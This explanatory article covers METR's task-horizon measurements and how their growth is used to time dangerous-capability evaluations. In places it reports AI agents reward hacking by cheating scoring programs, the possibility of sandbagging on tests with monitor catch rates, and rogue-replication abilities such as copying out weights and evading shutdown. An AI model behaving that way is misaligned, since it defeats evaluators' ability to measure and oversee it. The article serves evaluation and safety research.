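# Extrapolating AI task-horizon growth to schedule dangerous-capability evaluations

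## What a time horizon is and why evaluation dates need a forecast

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the working time a skilled human needs for the same task. The rate is usually 50%, and is assumed to be 50% when none is given. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its running record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, shows the best models' horizons rising roughly exponentially since 2019. Evaluators project that growth to estimate when AI systems might become able to do severe harm, and use the estimate to decide when to test next.

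METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit, and took its present name in December 2023. In April 2026, when The Indian Express profiled it, METR had about 30 staff and was funded mainly by private philanthropy. AI companies give it free computing credits but no money, though they can still have some control over what it publishes. For its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the text.

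### What evaluators test for

An AI agent is a language model inside a program, called a scaffold, that lets it act. The scaffold gives the model tools such as a command line, returns the result of each action and prompts it for the next one, until the model submits its work or the budget runs out. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can run a program it has written, read the error message and try a repair. The choice of scaffold can considerably affect a model's measured time horizon. In preliminary runs by METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of under an hour in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's, though the two sets of tasks were not identical.

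A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would make severe harm possible. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) assigns the question of whether the model is inclined to do it to a separate test, the alignment evaluation. The paper considers ability on its own because its rule of thumb treats a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues aims its developer never intended. Capability tests are better at finding a capability than at ruling one out. For example, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a model that gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after release.

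AI research automation is one of the two dangerous capabilities that concern METR most as precursors to AI systems taking control from humans. It means AI systems doing so much of AI development that progress speeds up sharply. METR sets the threshold at researchers working more than ten times as fast as they would without AI, or at any other route to a rapid "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. In The Indian Express, METR researchers' estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion would begin in 2026 ranged from under 1% to around 10%.

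Rogue replication means an AI system acquiring and keeping the resources to run independently of humans while evading shutdown. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided most of this into four abilities for their test suite RepliBench: obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing itself on other computers, and persisting there for long periods. They tested five leading models of the time on 86 tasks. None posed a credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of the components and were improving quickly.

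Both dangers would require a long stretch of connected work with setbacks along the way, not just an answer to one hard question. That is presumably why a measure of task length is useful here. The link is still loose, since no time horizon tasks involve evading the police. METR treats the horizon as a rough upper bound on what an agent could manage in the world, because agents have so far done worse in messy real settings than on tidy benchmark tasks. How long a horizon would be dangerous is therefore a matter of judgement.

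### One task, and what the number means

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, with length measured by how long skilled humans take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. One of METR's tasks is to write a short program that converts data files from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. Skilled humans take about 56 minutes, so a model that gets tasks of about that length right half the time has a time horizon of about 56 minutes. The paper also lists a nine-minute bug fix in the input files of a molecular simulation and an eight-hour job of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on more than a hundred tasks of different lengths. The same curve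 gives the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which is shorter by a factor of four to six for the models in the paper.

The hours in a time horizon refer to how long a task takes a person. An agent with a two-hour horizon may work for much less than two hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR. Running an agent for longer does not lengthen its horizon. A thousand one-hour maths problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. A long task in METR's sense can't be divided this way. An example is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes the next fault.

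A model can still be unreliable on tasks shorter than its time horizon. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original task suite. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate therefore mostly reflects a mix of tasks the model reliably completes and tasks it consistently fails, rather than an even chance of success on each task. Thomas Kwa, the original paper's first author, warned in a 2026 note for METR that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it makes sense to hand it to an AI.

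The tasks also cover only software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained and can be scored by a computer. The human times are those of a capable newcomer without inside knowledge of the project. Kwa reports that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and he puts the coffee-making horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, at about two minutes. Nathan Witkin, an AI researcher quoted in The Indian Express, goes further and considers the method so flawed that it is "a hair's breadth from being totally useless".

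Much of that criticism concerns the level of the horizon, but a schedule also depends on how fast the horizon grows. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's figure, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks inflates every model's horizon.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time is the time in which the best measured horizon doubles. Suppose that horizon is 2 hours today and doubles every 4 months. It reaches 4 hours after 4 months, 8 hours after 8 months, and 16 hours after 12. In general, with a current horizon h₀ and a doubling time d, the horizon after a time t is

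h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

and the wait until the horizon reaches some threshold H is

t = d × log₂(H / h₀).

The logarithm gives the number of doublings left. Going from 2 hours to 16 is a factor of eight, or three doublings, which take 12 months at 4 months each. These are round numbers for illustration, but they are realistic. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours in August 2025, and in May 2026 METR added a notice that its tasks no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

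Anyone who tracks the horizon in hours rather than doublings will tend to feel safer than they should. Eight months into the example, the horizon is still only half the threshold, but two thirds of the time until it reaches the threshold has passed.

The formula also shows how errors in its inputs shift the forecast date. If the true horizon today is 4 hours but the evaluator measured 2, one doubling has already happened and the crossing comes 4 months earlier than forecast, however far off the threshold is. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the distance to the threshold. At seven months per doubling, roughly the rate that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, the same three doublings take 21 months; at three months per doubling, they take nine. A reliable doubling time therefore matters a great deal for scheduling, but a badly wrong starting horizon can still use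 up all the warning time.

### Why a test at release can come too late

METR argued in a January 2025 post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that testing a powerful AI model just before release can't prevent harm that happens before then. A thief could steal the unreleased model, employees could misuse it, or an agent with aims its developer did not intend could sabotage research or copy out its own weights while working inside the company. Pre-release testing works well for cars and children's toys because their main danger is to the customer.

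Developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). OpenAI spent six months on safety work and refinement before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Developers may never release some models. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer on what AI companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected the companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. The sample is small, but a company that can speed up its own research has a reason not to sell the means to its rivals. If companies do keep these models internal, a rule that ties testing to release would miss the models that matter most for AI research automation. *Internal Deployment Gaps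 in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a company's internal use of its models also determines which products exist later, and how soon.

Capability also grows between tests. If the best agents' time horizon doubles every 4 months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 in six months, so a six-month-old result describes much weaker agents. A single model can also gain abilities after its test because, as Shevlane and colleagues observe, developers continue training released models and users find better ways to prompt them. Waiting until somebody notices a jump in capability is a poor solution. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks down a developer's commitment to do roughly that, because by the time anyone notices the jump, it may already be larger than the safeguards can handle.

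The test itself also takes time, usually at least one to two weeks at METR. METR runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. These could in theory finish in a day, but infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and reviewers have to look for runs in which the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the job. Less familiar tests take longer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests, so their results can be shallow.

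After a worrying result, the developer may need to find out where the capability came from, change the training method, delay a planned training run or strengthen its security. Stronger security has to be in place before the model is finished. METR notes that a company can withdraw a model from the public or stop using it internally, but the weights remain, and somebody may steal them. For that risk, even a test on the day training ends is late. The developer therefore needs evidence from a weaker predecessor and a forecast, stated or not, of how much stronger the next model will be.

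Response time is the time needed to run an evaluation, judge the results and put safeguards in place. Suppose it is three months, and suppose the danger begins at a 16-hour horizon, which is 12 months away as in the calculation above. The evaluation must then start by month 9, when the horizon is only about 9.5 hours. An evaluator who waits to measure a 16-hour horizon will get a correct result, but too late to put safeguards in place before the danger begins. If the horizon turns out to double every three months, it will reach 16 hours in month 9, just as the evaluation starts.

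Evaluators do not have the staff to test continuously. METR says that its capacity is limited, and its tracker lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without a time horizon. It can, however, estimate how long a result will hold. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR projected an aggressive upper bound on OpenAI's progress over the following six months and concluded that further development would pose a low risk of either danger in that time, unless the trend broke. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined internal models at four companies, in a format that METR designed to repeat periodically, regardless of the companies' release dates.

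Testing too late is worse than testing too early, because an early test wastes some effort, while a late one may find a company with a dangerous model and no safeguards ready. For that reason, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that safety policy assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. How much shorter depends on the uncertainty in the current horizon, the doubling time and the threshold. Evaluators must then decide how long they can wait before testing again, given that the date the horizon will cross the threshold is uncertain.

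## Measuring the current time horizon and its error

METR's curve is based on a limited set of tasks, so the error in a measured horizon can be very large. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval (a range of plausible values) of 5 to 66 hours. Anthropic released the model in February 2026. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, which is 15 months of progress at 4 months per doubling.

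### Timing people on the tasks

METR's original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. The other 66 are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. METR needed these to measure old models such as GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds.

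Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. RE-Bench tasks count as eight hours, and an agent succeeds on one if it matches the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours. The researchers had no usable human attempts for 21 HCAST tasks, so they estimated those times themselves.

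The human times are unreliable in some places. Successful times come from only 286 of the 558 human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the people were a very small and biased sample of METR's own peers. The times also depend heavily on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to repair METR's own code as the programmers who maintain it. METR's times are close to contractor times, so a task it rates at two hours could take a maintainer 24 minutes or much less.

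### Fitting the curve

METR first turns each agent run into a success or a failure. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. With logarithms to base 2, the formula is

p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task, t is the task's human time, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On a task exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and p = σ(0) = 50%. The chance reaches 80% where the expression inside σ equals 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, so the 80% horizon is

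h₈₀ = h / 2^(1.386/β).

With β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon.

HCAST contains families of similar tasks, and when fitting the curve METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. Nine variants of the same problem therefore count as three tasks in total.

Suppose an agent makes six runs at each of four unrelated tasks, with these invented results:

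| Human time | Successes in six runs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 | 84% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 64% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 36% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 16% |

These results are most probable when h = 2 hours and β = 0.56, which gives the agent a 50% horizon of 2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 22 minutes.

Suppose the agent had succeeded three times on the 16-hour task instead of once, with all other results the same. The 50% horizon would rise to 4.9 hours. Two extra successes in 24 runs would thus add 1.3 doublings, or about five months of progress at 4 months per doubling. The 80% horizon would fall to about 11 minutes, even though the agent did better, because the extra successes flatten the curve so that it crosses 50% at a longer task length and 80% at a shorter one.

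Something similar may have happened with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that, on the original suite, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. GPT-5, released in August, had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 26 minutes. An evaluator who watched only the 80% horizon would have concluded that the best agents had hardly improved since August, even though the 50% horizon had doubled.

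### The confidence interval

METR calculates the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap, a way of estimating from one set of results how much another set might have differed. It draws task families at random from the suite, putting each one back after drawing it, so some families can appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each drawn family, and runs on each drawn task, in the same way. It fits a new curve to the resulting collection and records the horizon. METR repeats this process 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval.

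The bootstrap draws whole families because an agent that can solve one variant of a problem can probably solve the others. Treating the variants as independent evidence would make the interval too narrow.

Most of the width of the confidence interval comes from the choice of tasks, so repeating the runs would not narrow it much. Two tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in how hard they are for a model. The resulting error affects all models alike, so the ranking of two models is more reliable than the estimated time horizon of either. The error still matters to an evaluator who has set a danger threshold in hours, because it shifts a model's estimated distance from that threshold.

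In January 2026 METR replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, or TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR published these horizons, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Original suite | TH1.1 |
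|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The additional long tasks reduced uncertainty most at the upper end of the range. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. METR still describes the intervals as very wide.

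GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% when the task suite changed, although the model had not. At 4 months per doubling, that is a shift of two and a half months. The new estimate lies inside the old interval, but this is limited support for that interval, which shows how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share 155 tasks, some of them in revised form. The changes to the suite also raised the measured rate of growth, because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones.

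METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in TH1.1 and relied on estimates for the other 26. The bootstrap treats every human time as given, so the interval doesn't account for the possibility that these estimates are all wrong in the same direction. If people actually need only half as long as estimated for the long tasks, the horizons of the strongest models could be up to twice as high as they should be.

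An error in the calculation can also shift the estimated horizons of all strong models at once. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty in the curve fitting that keeps a few unusual results from pushing h and β to extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling. The TH1.1 figures in the table predate this correction. An evaluator who compares January and April figures should recalculate the January ones first, or the correction will look like slower progress.

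### When the agent runs out of tasks it fails

A task suite is saturated when a model fails so few of its tasks that the results can't set an upper limit on the model's ability. Failures are needed to estimate where the success curve falls as tasks get longer. If the imaginary agent above had succeeded in all 24 runs, the results would fit a horizon of a hundred hours, and they would fit a thousand hours even better.

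A task suite can be nearly saturated well before an agent solves every task. If the agent fails only a few long tasks, many bootstrap samples will include hardly any of those failures and will therefore give enormous horizon estimates. The many shorter tasks constrain the lower bound. This makes the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 lopsided. Its upper bound is 5.5 times the central estimate, which is 2.4 times the lower bound. David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

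In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked how long a time horizon its original task suite could measure. It constructed a hypothetical "composite" agent that matches the best real agent's performance on each task. The composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes when METR excluded tasks it suspected were faulty. METR treated this as a minimum for the longest horizon the suite could properly measure. The composite somewhat overstates the suite's range because it uses the luckiest agent's result on each task, and some of those results may have involved cheating.

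GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, just under two doublings below the composite's 10 hours. METR judged that the suite was not yet saturated. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours on the enlarged suite, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even that suite as nearly saturated.

Faulty tasks cause a related problem, because an agent can fail them however capable it is. METR reviewed failed runs and found seven tasks that had ambiguous instructions or required tools the agent did not have. Without them, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's rose by the same proportion, about 28%, so the ratio between the two horizons stayed about the same. METR warns that this procedure is heavily biased because it examined only failures. Also searching for tasks that are too easy to pass might have lowered the estimates.

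When a model exhausts the task suite at the 50% level, its 80% horizon is a useful second reading, but it cannot restore the missing upper limit on what the agent might sometimes manage. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI progress, thinks the worry about saturation is overdone. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he responds to the claim that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR measured in spring 2026, had "broken" the graph. He points out that the model exhausts the suite only at the 50% level, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95% success. The 80% crossing does fall among shorter tasks, where METR has more data and better human times. But METR reads both crossings off the same two-parameter curve, and results on a few long tasks can tilt it, as in the worked example. METR explains on its tracker that measuring success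 at 99% would need many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

### Runs in which the agent cheats

METR's reviewers look for reward hacking, in which the agent cheats the scoring program. They count a run as a failure if the cheating is unambiguous and made the run look successful.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had GPT-5 search 385 runs for signs of cheating. It flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed 14. In an earlier trial, the same monitor had caught 95% of known cases. The 14 confirmed runs were only about 4% of the HCAST and RE-Bench runs, but counting them as failures lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes, the official estimate, and the upper bound from 10 hours to 6. With every cheating run counted as a success and the seven faulty tasks removed, the horizon was about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper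 bound of 17.4 hours. This most generous estimate was almost double the official one, but METR considered even that figure far from concerning.

For a stronger model, the choice of scoring rule can affect the estimate more than all the errors the confidence interval covers. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it assessed in June 2026, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. The highest figure is over 4.5 doublings above the lowest, which is more than 18 months of growth at 4 months per doubling. The task suite can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so neither of the two higher figures can be used as a measurement.

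Any rule for scoring runs in which the agent cheated can bias the estimated horizon. Marking such a run as a failure understates the agent's ability if it could have done the task honestly, while marking it as a success may credit the agent with work it couldn't do. Dropping the run assumes that the agent would have done about as well on that task as on the others, which is doubtful if agents cheat mainly when they are stuck. An evaluator who wants to rule out danger has reason to calculate the horizon under more than one rule, and to treat a large gap between the results as a sign that the measurement has failed.

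### Token budgets, scaffolds and hidden ability

An agent can also score too low because the evaluator gave it poor conditions, such as too small a token budget. This budget limits how much text the model may read and write during an attempt, measured in tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words). METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had allowed up to then, partly because the way it had to connect to the model used more tokens per action. To check whether the budget was large enough, METR plotted the horizon against the number of tokens used, counting unfinished runs as failures. The horizon rose only modestly beyond 5 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably have changed little.

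The scaffold can matter more, as the low result in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold showed. METR suspects that Codex suits a different style of work than METR's tasks require. METR also tried a simple scaffold with automatic compaction, which shortens the record of earlier work so that the agent can continue, but this too seemed to do worse than its usual scaffold. METR now chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the agent on a separate, larger set. This keeps METR from tuning the scaffold to the tasks that determine the horizon, but it doesn't rule out a better one. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied, without verifying it, on OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared every technique it knew of that greatly improved performance.

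The software that runs the tests had a smaller effect. When METR moved from its own system, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, it ran five models on the original tasks in both. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only the scores of o3 and GPT-4o differed by a statistically significant amount, and both models scored higher in Vivaria. On the new suite, o3's horizon was 116 minutes in one system and 119 in the other.

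A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR thinks GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily have recognised its tasks as tests. METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's written reasoning, using an automatic monitor for some, and found no sign that the model had considered holding back. The monitor raised seven alarms, all false. In an earlier trial, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. METR acknowledges that sandbagging might leave no direct evidence.

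METR therefore compared the result with evidence from outside the suite. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two projects that it estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a text-based adventure game, and a program that tells people when and where to stargaze. Staff scored the work by hand. The model failed all five attempts at each project, including three made by an early version of the model, and GPT-5 had failed just as often. Ten failures cannot establish the model's time horizon, but they would be surprising if it were far above 20 hours.

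### The longer suite of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The task suite behind them, TH2, adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

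The longer tasks address saturation because the best models can still fail at them, but they make the measurement depend more on estimated human times. Measuring those times properly would be slow and expensive. Having three people spend a 40-hour week on each of 20 tasks would take 2,400 hours, nearly as much as all the human attempts in the 2025 paper combined, and some attempts would fail.

The latest reported time horizon is about one human work week, for recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this figure to The Information, a technology news outlet. If a work week means 40 hours, the figure is 1.7 doublings above Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Part of that difference may come from the change of tasks, since the previous change raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, so nine months of progress may not explain all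 of it.

Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A work-week horizon therefore describes tasks with a checkable answer, and an evaluator cannot assume that an agent with that horizon could direct a week of research.

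## Estimating the doubling time

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the horizons of successive record-setting models. Its January 2026 figures range from 89 to 196 days, though they describe largely the same models. Most of that gap comes from the choice of start date, and some from the choice of tasks.

### Fitting the line

On a logarithmic scale every doubling is a step of the same height, so exponential growth looks like a straight line. The analyst plots the base-2 logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and fits

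log₂ h = a + b × D.

Here D is the release date in months after some starting point, a is the height of the line at that point, and b is the number of doublings per month. Fitting the line means choosing a and b to minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The doubling time is 1/b months, so if b is 0.25, the horizon doubles every four months.

The fit includes only models with a longer horizon than any model released before them, because a weak new model doesn't change what the best agents can do. Of the 33 models that METR measured on its original suite, 17 met this criterion.

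Seven of the models that METR ran on its TH1.1 suite are enough to follow the calculation:

| Model | Release | Horizon (minutes) | log₂ of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | November 2023 | 3.6 | 1.85 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 | 2.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 5.91 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 7.74 |
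| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 8.32 |

The line through all seven points has a slope of 0.235 doublings per month, which gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, or about 130 days. METR's fit to a longer list of models gives 131 days for the period since 2023. Without the two versions of GPT-4, the line begins in 2024, its slope rises to 0.340, and the doubling time falls to about 90 days, compared with METR's figure of 89 days for that period.

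The start date matters this much because the horizon grew unevenly. It grew by only half a doubling in the 14 months between the first GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then by 3.6 doublings in the nine months between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A line that begins in 2024 leaves out most of the slow period but includes all of the fast one.

A short window also makes the result depend heavily on single models. If GPT-4o drops out of the five-model fit, the doubling time goes from 90 days to 120. The usual formula for the standard error of a slope shows why:

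SE(b) = s / √Σ(D − D̄)²

where s is the typical scatter of the points around the line and D̄ is the average release date. The sum under the root is 827 for the seven models and 189 for the five. With the same scatter, the slope since 2024 is therefore only about half as precise as the slope since 2023. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for its fit since 2023 and none for its fit since 2024.

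An even shorter window is close to useless. Lee notes that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Those two points alone would give a doubling time of two months. But the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide that its true horizon could have been shorter than GPT-5.2's.

### Published doubling times

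METR's 2025 paper estimated a doubling time of about seven months and added that growth might have sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 update, reports that this faster rate was one doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points. METR had named 2024 as the possible turning point before most of the 2025 models existed, which reduces the risk of finding a false acceleration by choosing the start date after seeing the data. When METR repeated the fit in January 2026 with those models included, the doubling time on the original suite was still 109 days, or 3.6 months. This is better evidence of a real change of pace than the six points were, although the new fit also includes those points.

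The table below lists METR's published estimates. Brackets show confidence intervals, in days, where METR's January post gives them, and the last column shows the yearly growth each doubling time implies.

| Published | Task suite | Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Original | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | Original | since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6 times |
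| January 2026 | Original | since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 times |
| January 2026 | Original | since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| January 2026 | TH1.1, with original figures for the three oldest models | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | TH2 | up to late 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

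The three January fits on the original suite are comparable because they differ only in start date. A doubling time of 109 days means tenfold growth in a year, compared with less than fourfold for 196 days. The fits since 2023 on the original suite and on TH1.1 are also roughly comparable. They differ mainly in their tasks, but their models only partly overlap because METR re-estimated just 14 of its 33 models on TH1.1.

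The two fits since 2019 agree almost exactly, but that is weak evidence that the suites agree, because both fits use the same figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR carried over the old figures rather than rerun these models on TH1.1, which would have required large changes to the scaffold. These are the earliest points in the fits, and points at the ends of a line have the most influence on its slope. METR also found the combined trend slightly less straight than the original one, as one would expect if growth had sped up.

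Kinniment and colleagues put the November figure at about 110 days. That is slower than 89 days and faster than 131, but TH2 has different tasks, so neither comparison shows whether progress has slowed down or sped up since January. To find out, METR would have to fit the same models on both suites. It is also easy to attach a rate to the wrong chart. Newsroom America, for example, gives four months as the doubling time of METR's original plot, for which METR had published seven.

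Another defect of the January figures is that they predate METR's March correction to its curve fitting. METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons more than earlier ones, which made the line slightly less steep. If we take the largest reduction, 20%, off the four strongest models in the seven-model example and leave the others unchanged, the doubling time lengthens by about a week when measured from 2023 and by five days when measured from 2024. This effect is minor compared with that of the choice of start date.

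### How the tasks change the slope

For models released since 2023, switching from the original suite to TH1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 to 131 days because it lowered the trend line for the earliest of these models and raised it for the latest.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it did not select them by a rigid rule. It considers the new suite better, and accepts a slight change in the quantity being estimated in exchange. The new doubling time of 131 days is barely inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, even though TH1.1 kept most of the old tasks. The choice of tasks is therefore reason to treat the estimate with at least as much caution as the interval implies.

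Critics note that few tasks determine the recent part of the trend. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range of the best models' horizons that year. The topics of these tasks are public, and the post argues that a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, and might do so unintentionally. One reader replied that the case for exponential growth also includes earlier years of the trend and similar trends in other datasets.

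That reply is a fair defence of exponential growth in general, but a weaker one of the 89-day figure, which depends mostly on models from 2025. If developers trained more heavily on METR-like work that year, that would inflate the newest horizons but not the older ones, and the measured doubling time would be too short for software work in general. An evaluator who used it would test too often, which would waste staff time but wouldn't leave a dangerous model unexamined.

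### Why the rate is better known than the level

An error that affects all models equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time. If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, every point is one doubling too high, but the estimated doubling time is unchanged.

An error changes the slope of the line when it affects some models more than others, so it has to grow with task length to distort the estimated growth rate. Suppose the human times are double what they should be, but only for the long tasks. Correcting them halves the horizons of the four strongest models in the example and leaves the other three unchanged, which raises the doubling time since 2023 from 130 days to 157.

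*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) looks for such errors in the human times. METR's intervals leave out the uncertainty from sparse, failed and missing human attempts. The analysis includes this uncertainty and traces its effect on the models' horizons and then on the doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

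The horizons were less stable. Including uncertainty in the human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The largest effect was from a hypothetical systematic error. If METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than the people they represent by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

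A factor of 2.3 in the horizon is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months of progress at 4 months per doubling. A 10% error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date by that much only if the threshold is 12 doublings away. Starting from a two-hour horizon, 12 doublings lead to tasks of more than 8,000 hours, about four years of full-time work. For nearer thresholds, errors in the human times affect the forecast more by shifting the estimated horizon than by changing the estimated doubling time.

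The result is preliminary. It comes from a pseudonymous blog post of late November 2026, whose author says that AI wrote practically all of the code and has published it for others to check. The result also concerns only human times, and a doubling time that is robust to those can still change from 131 to 89 days when the start date moves by a year.

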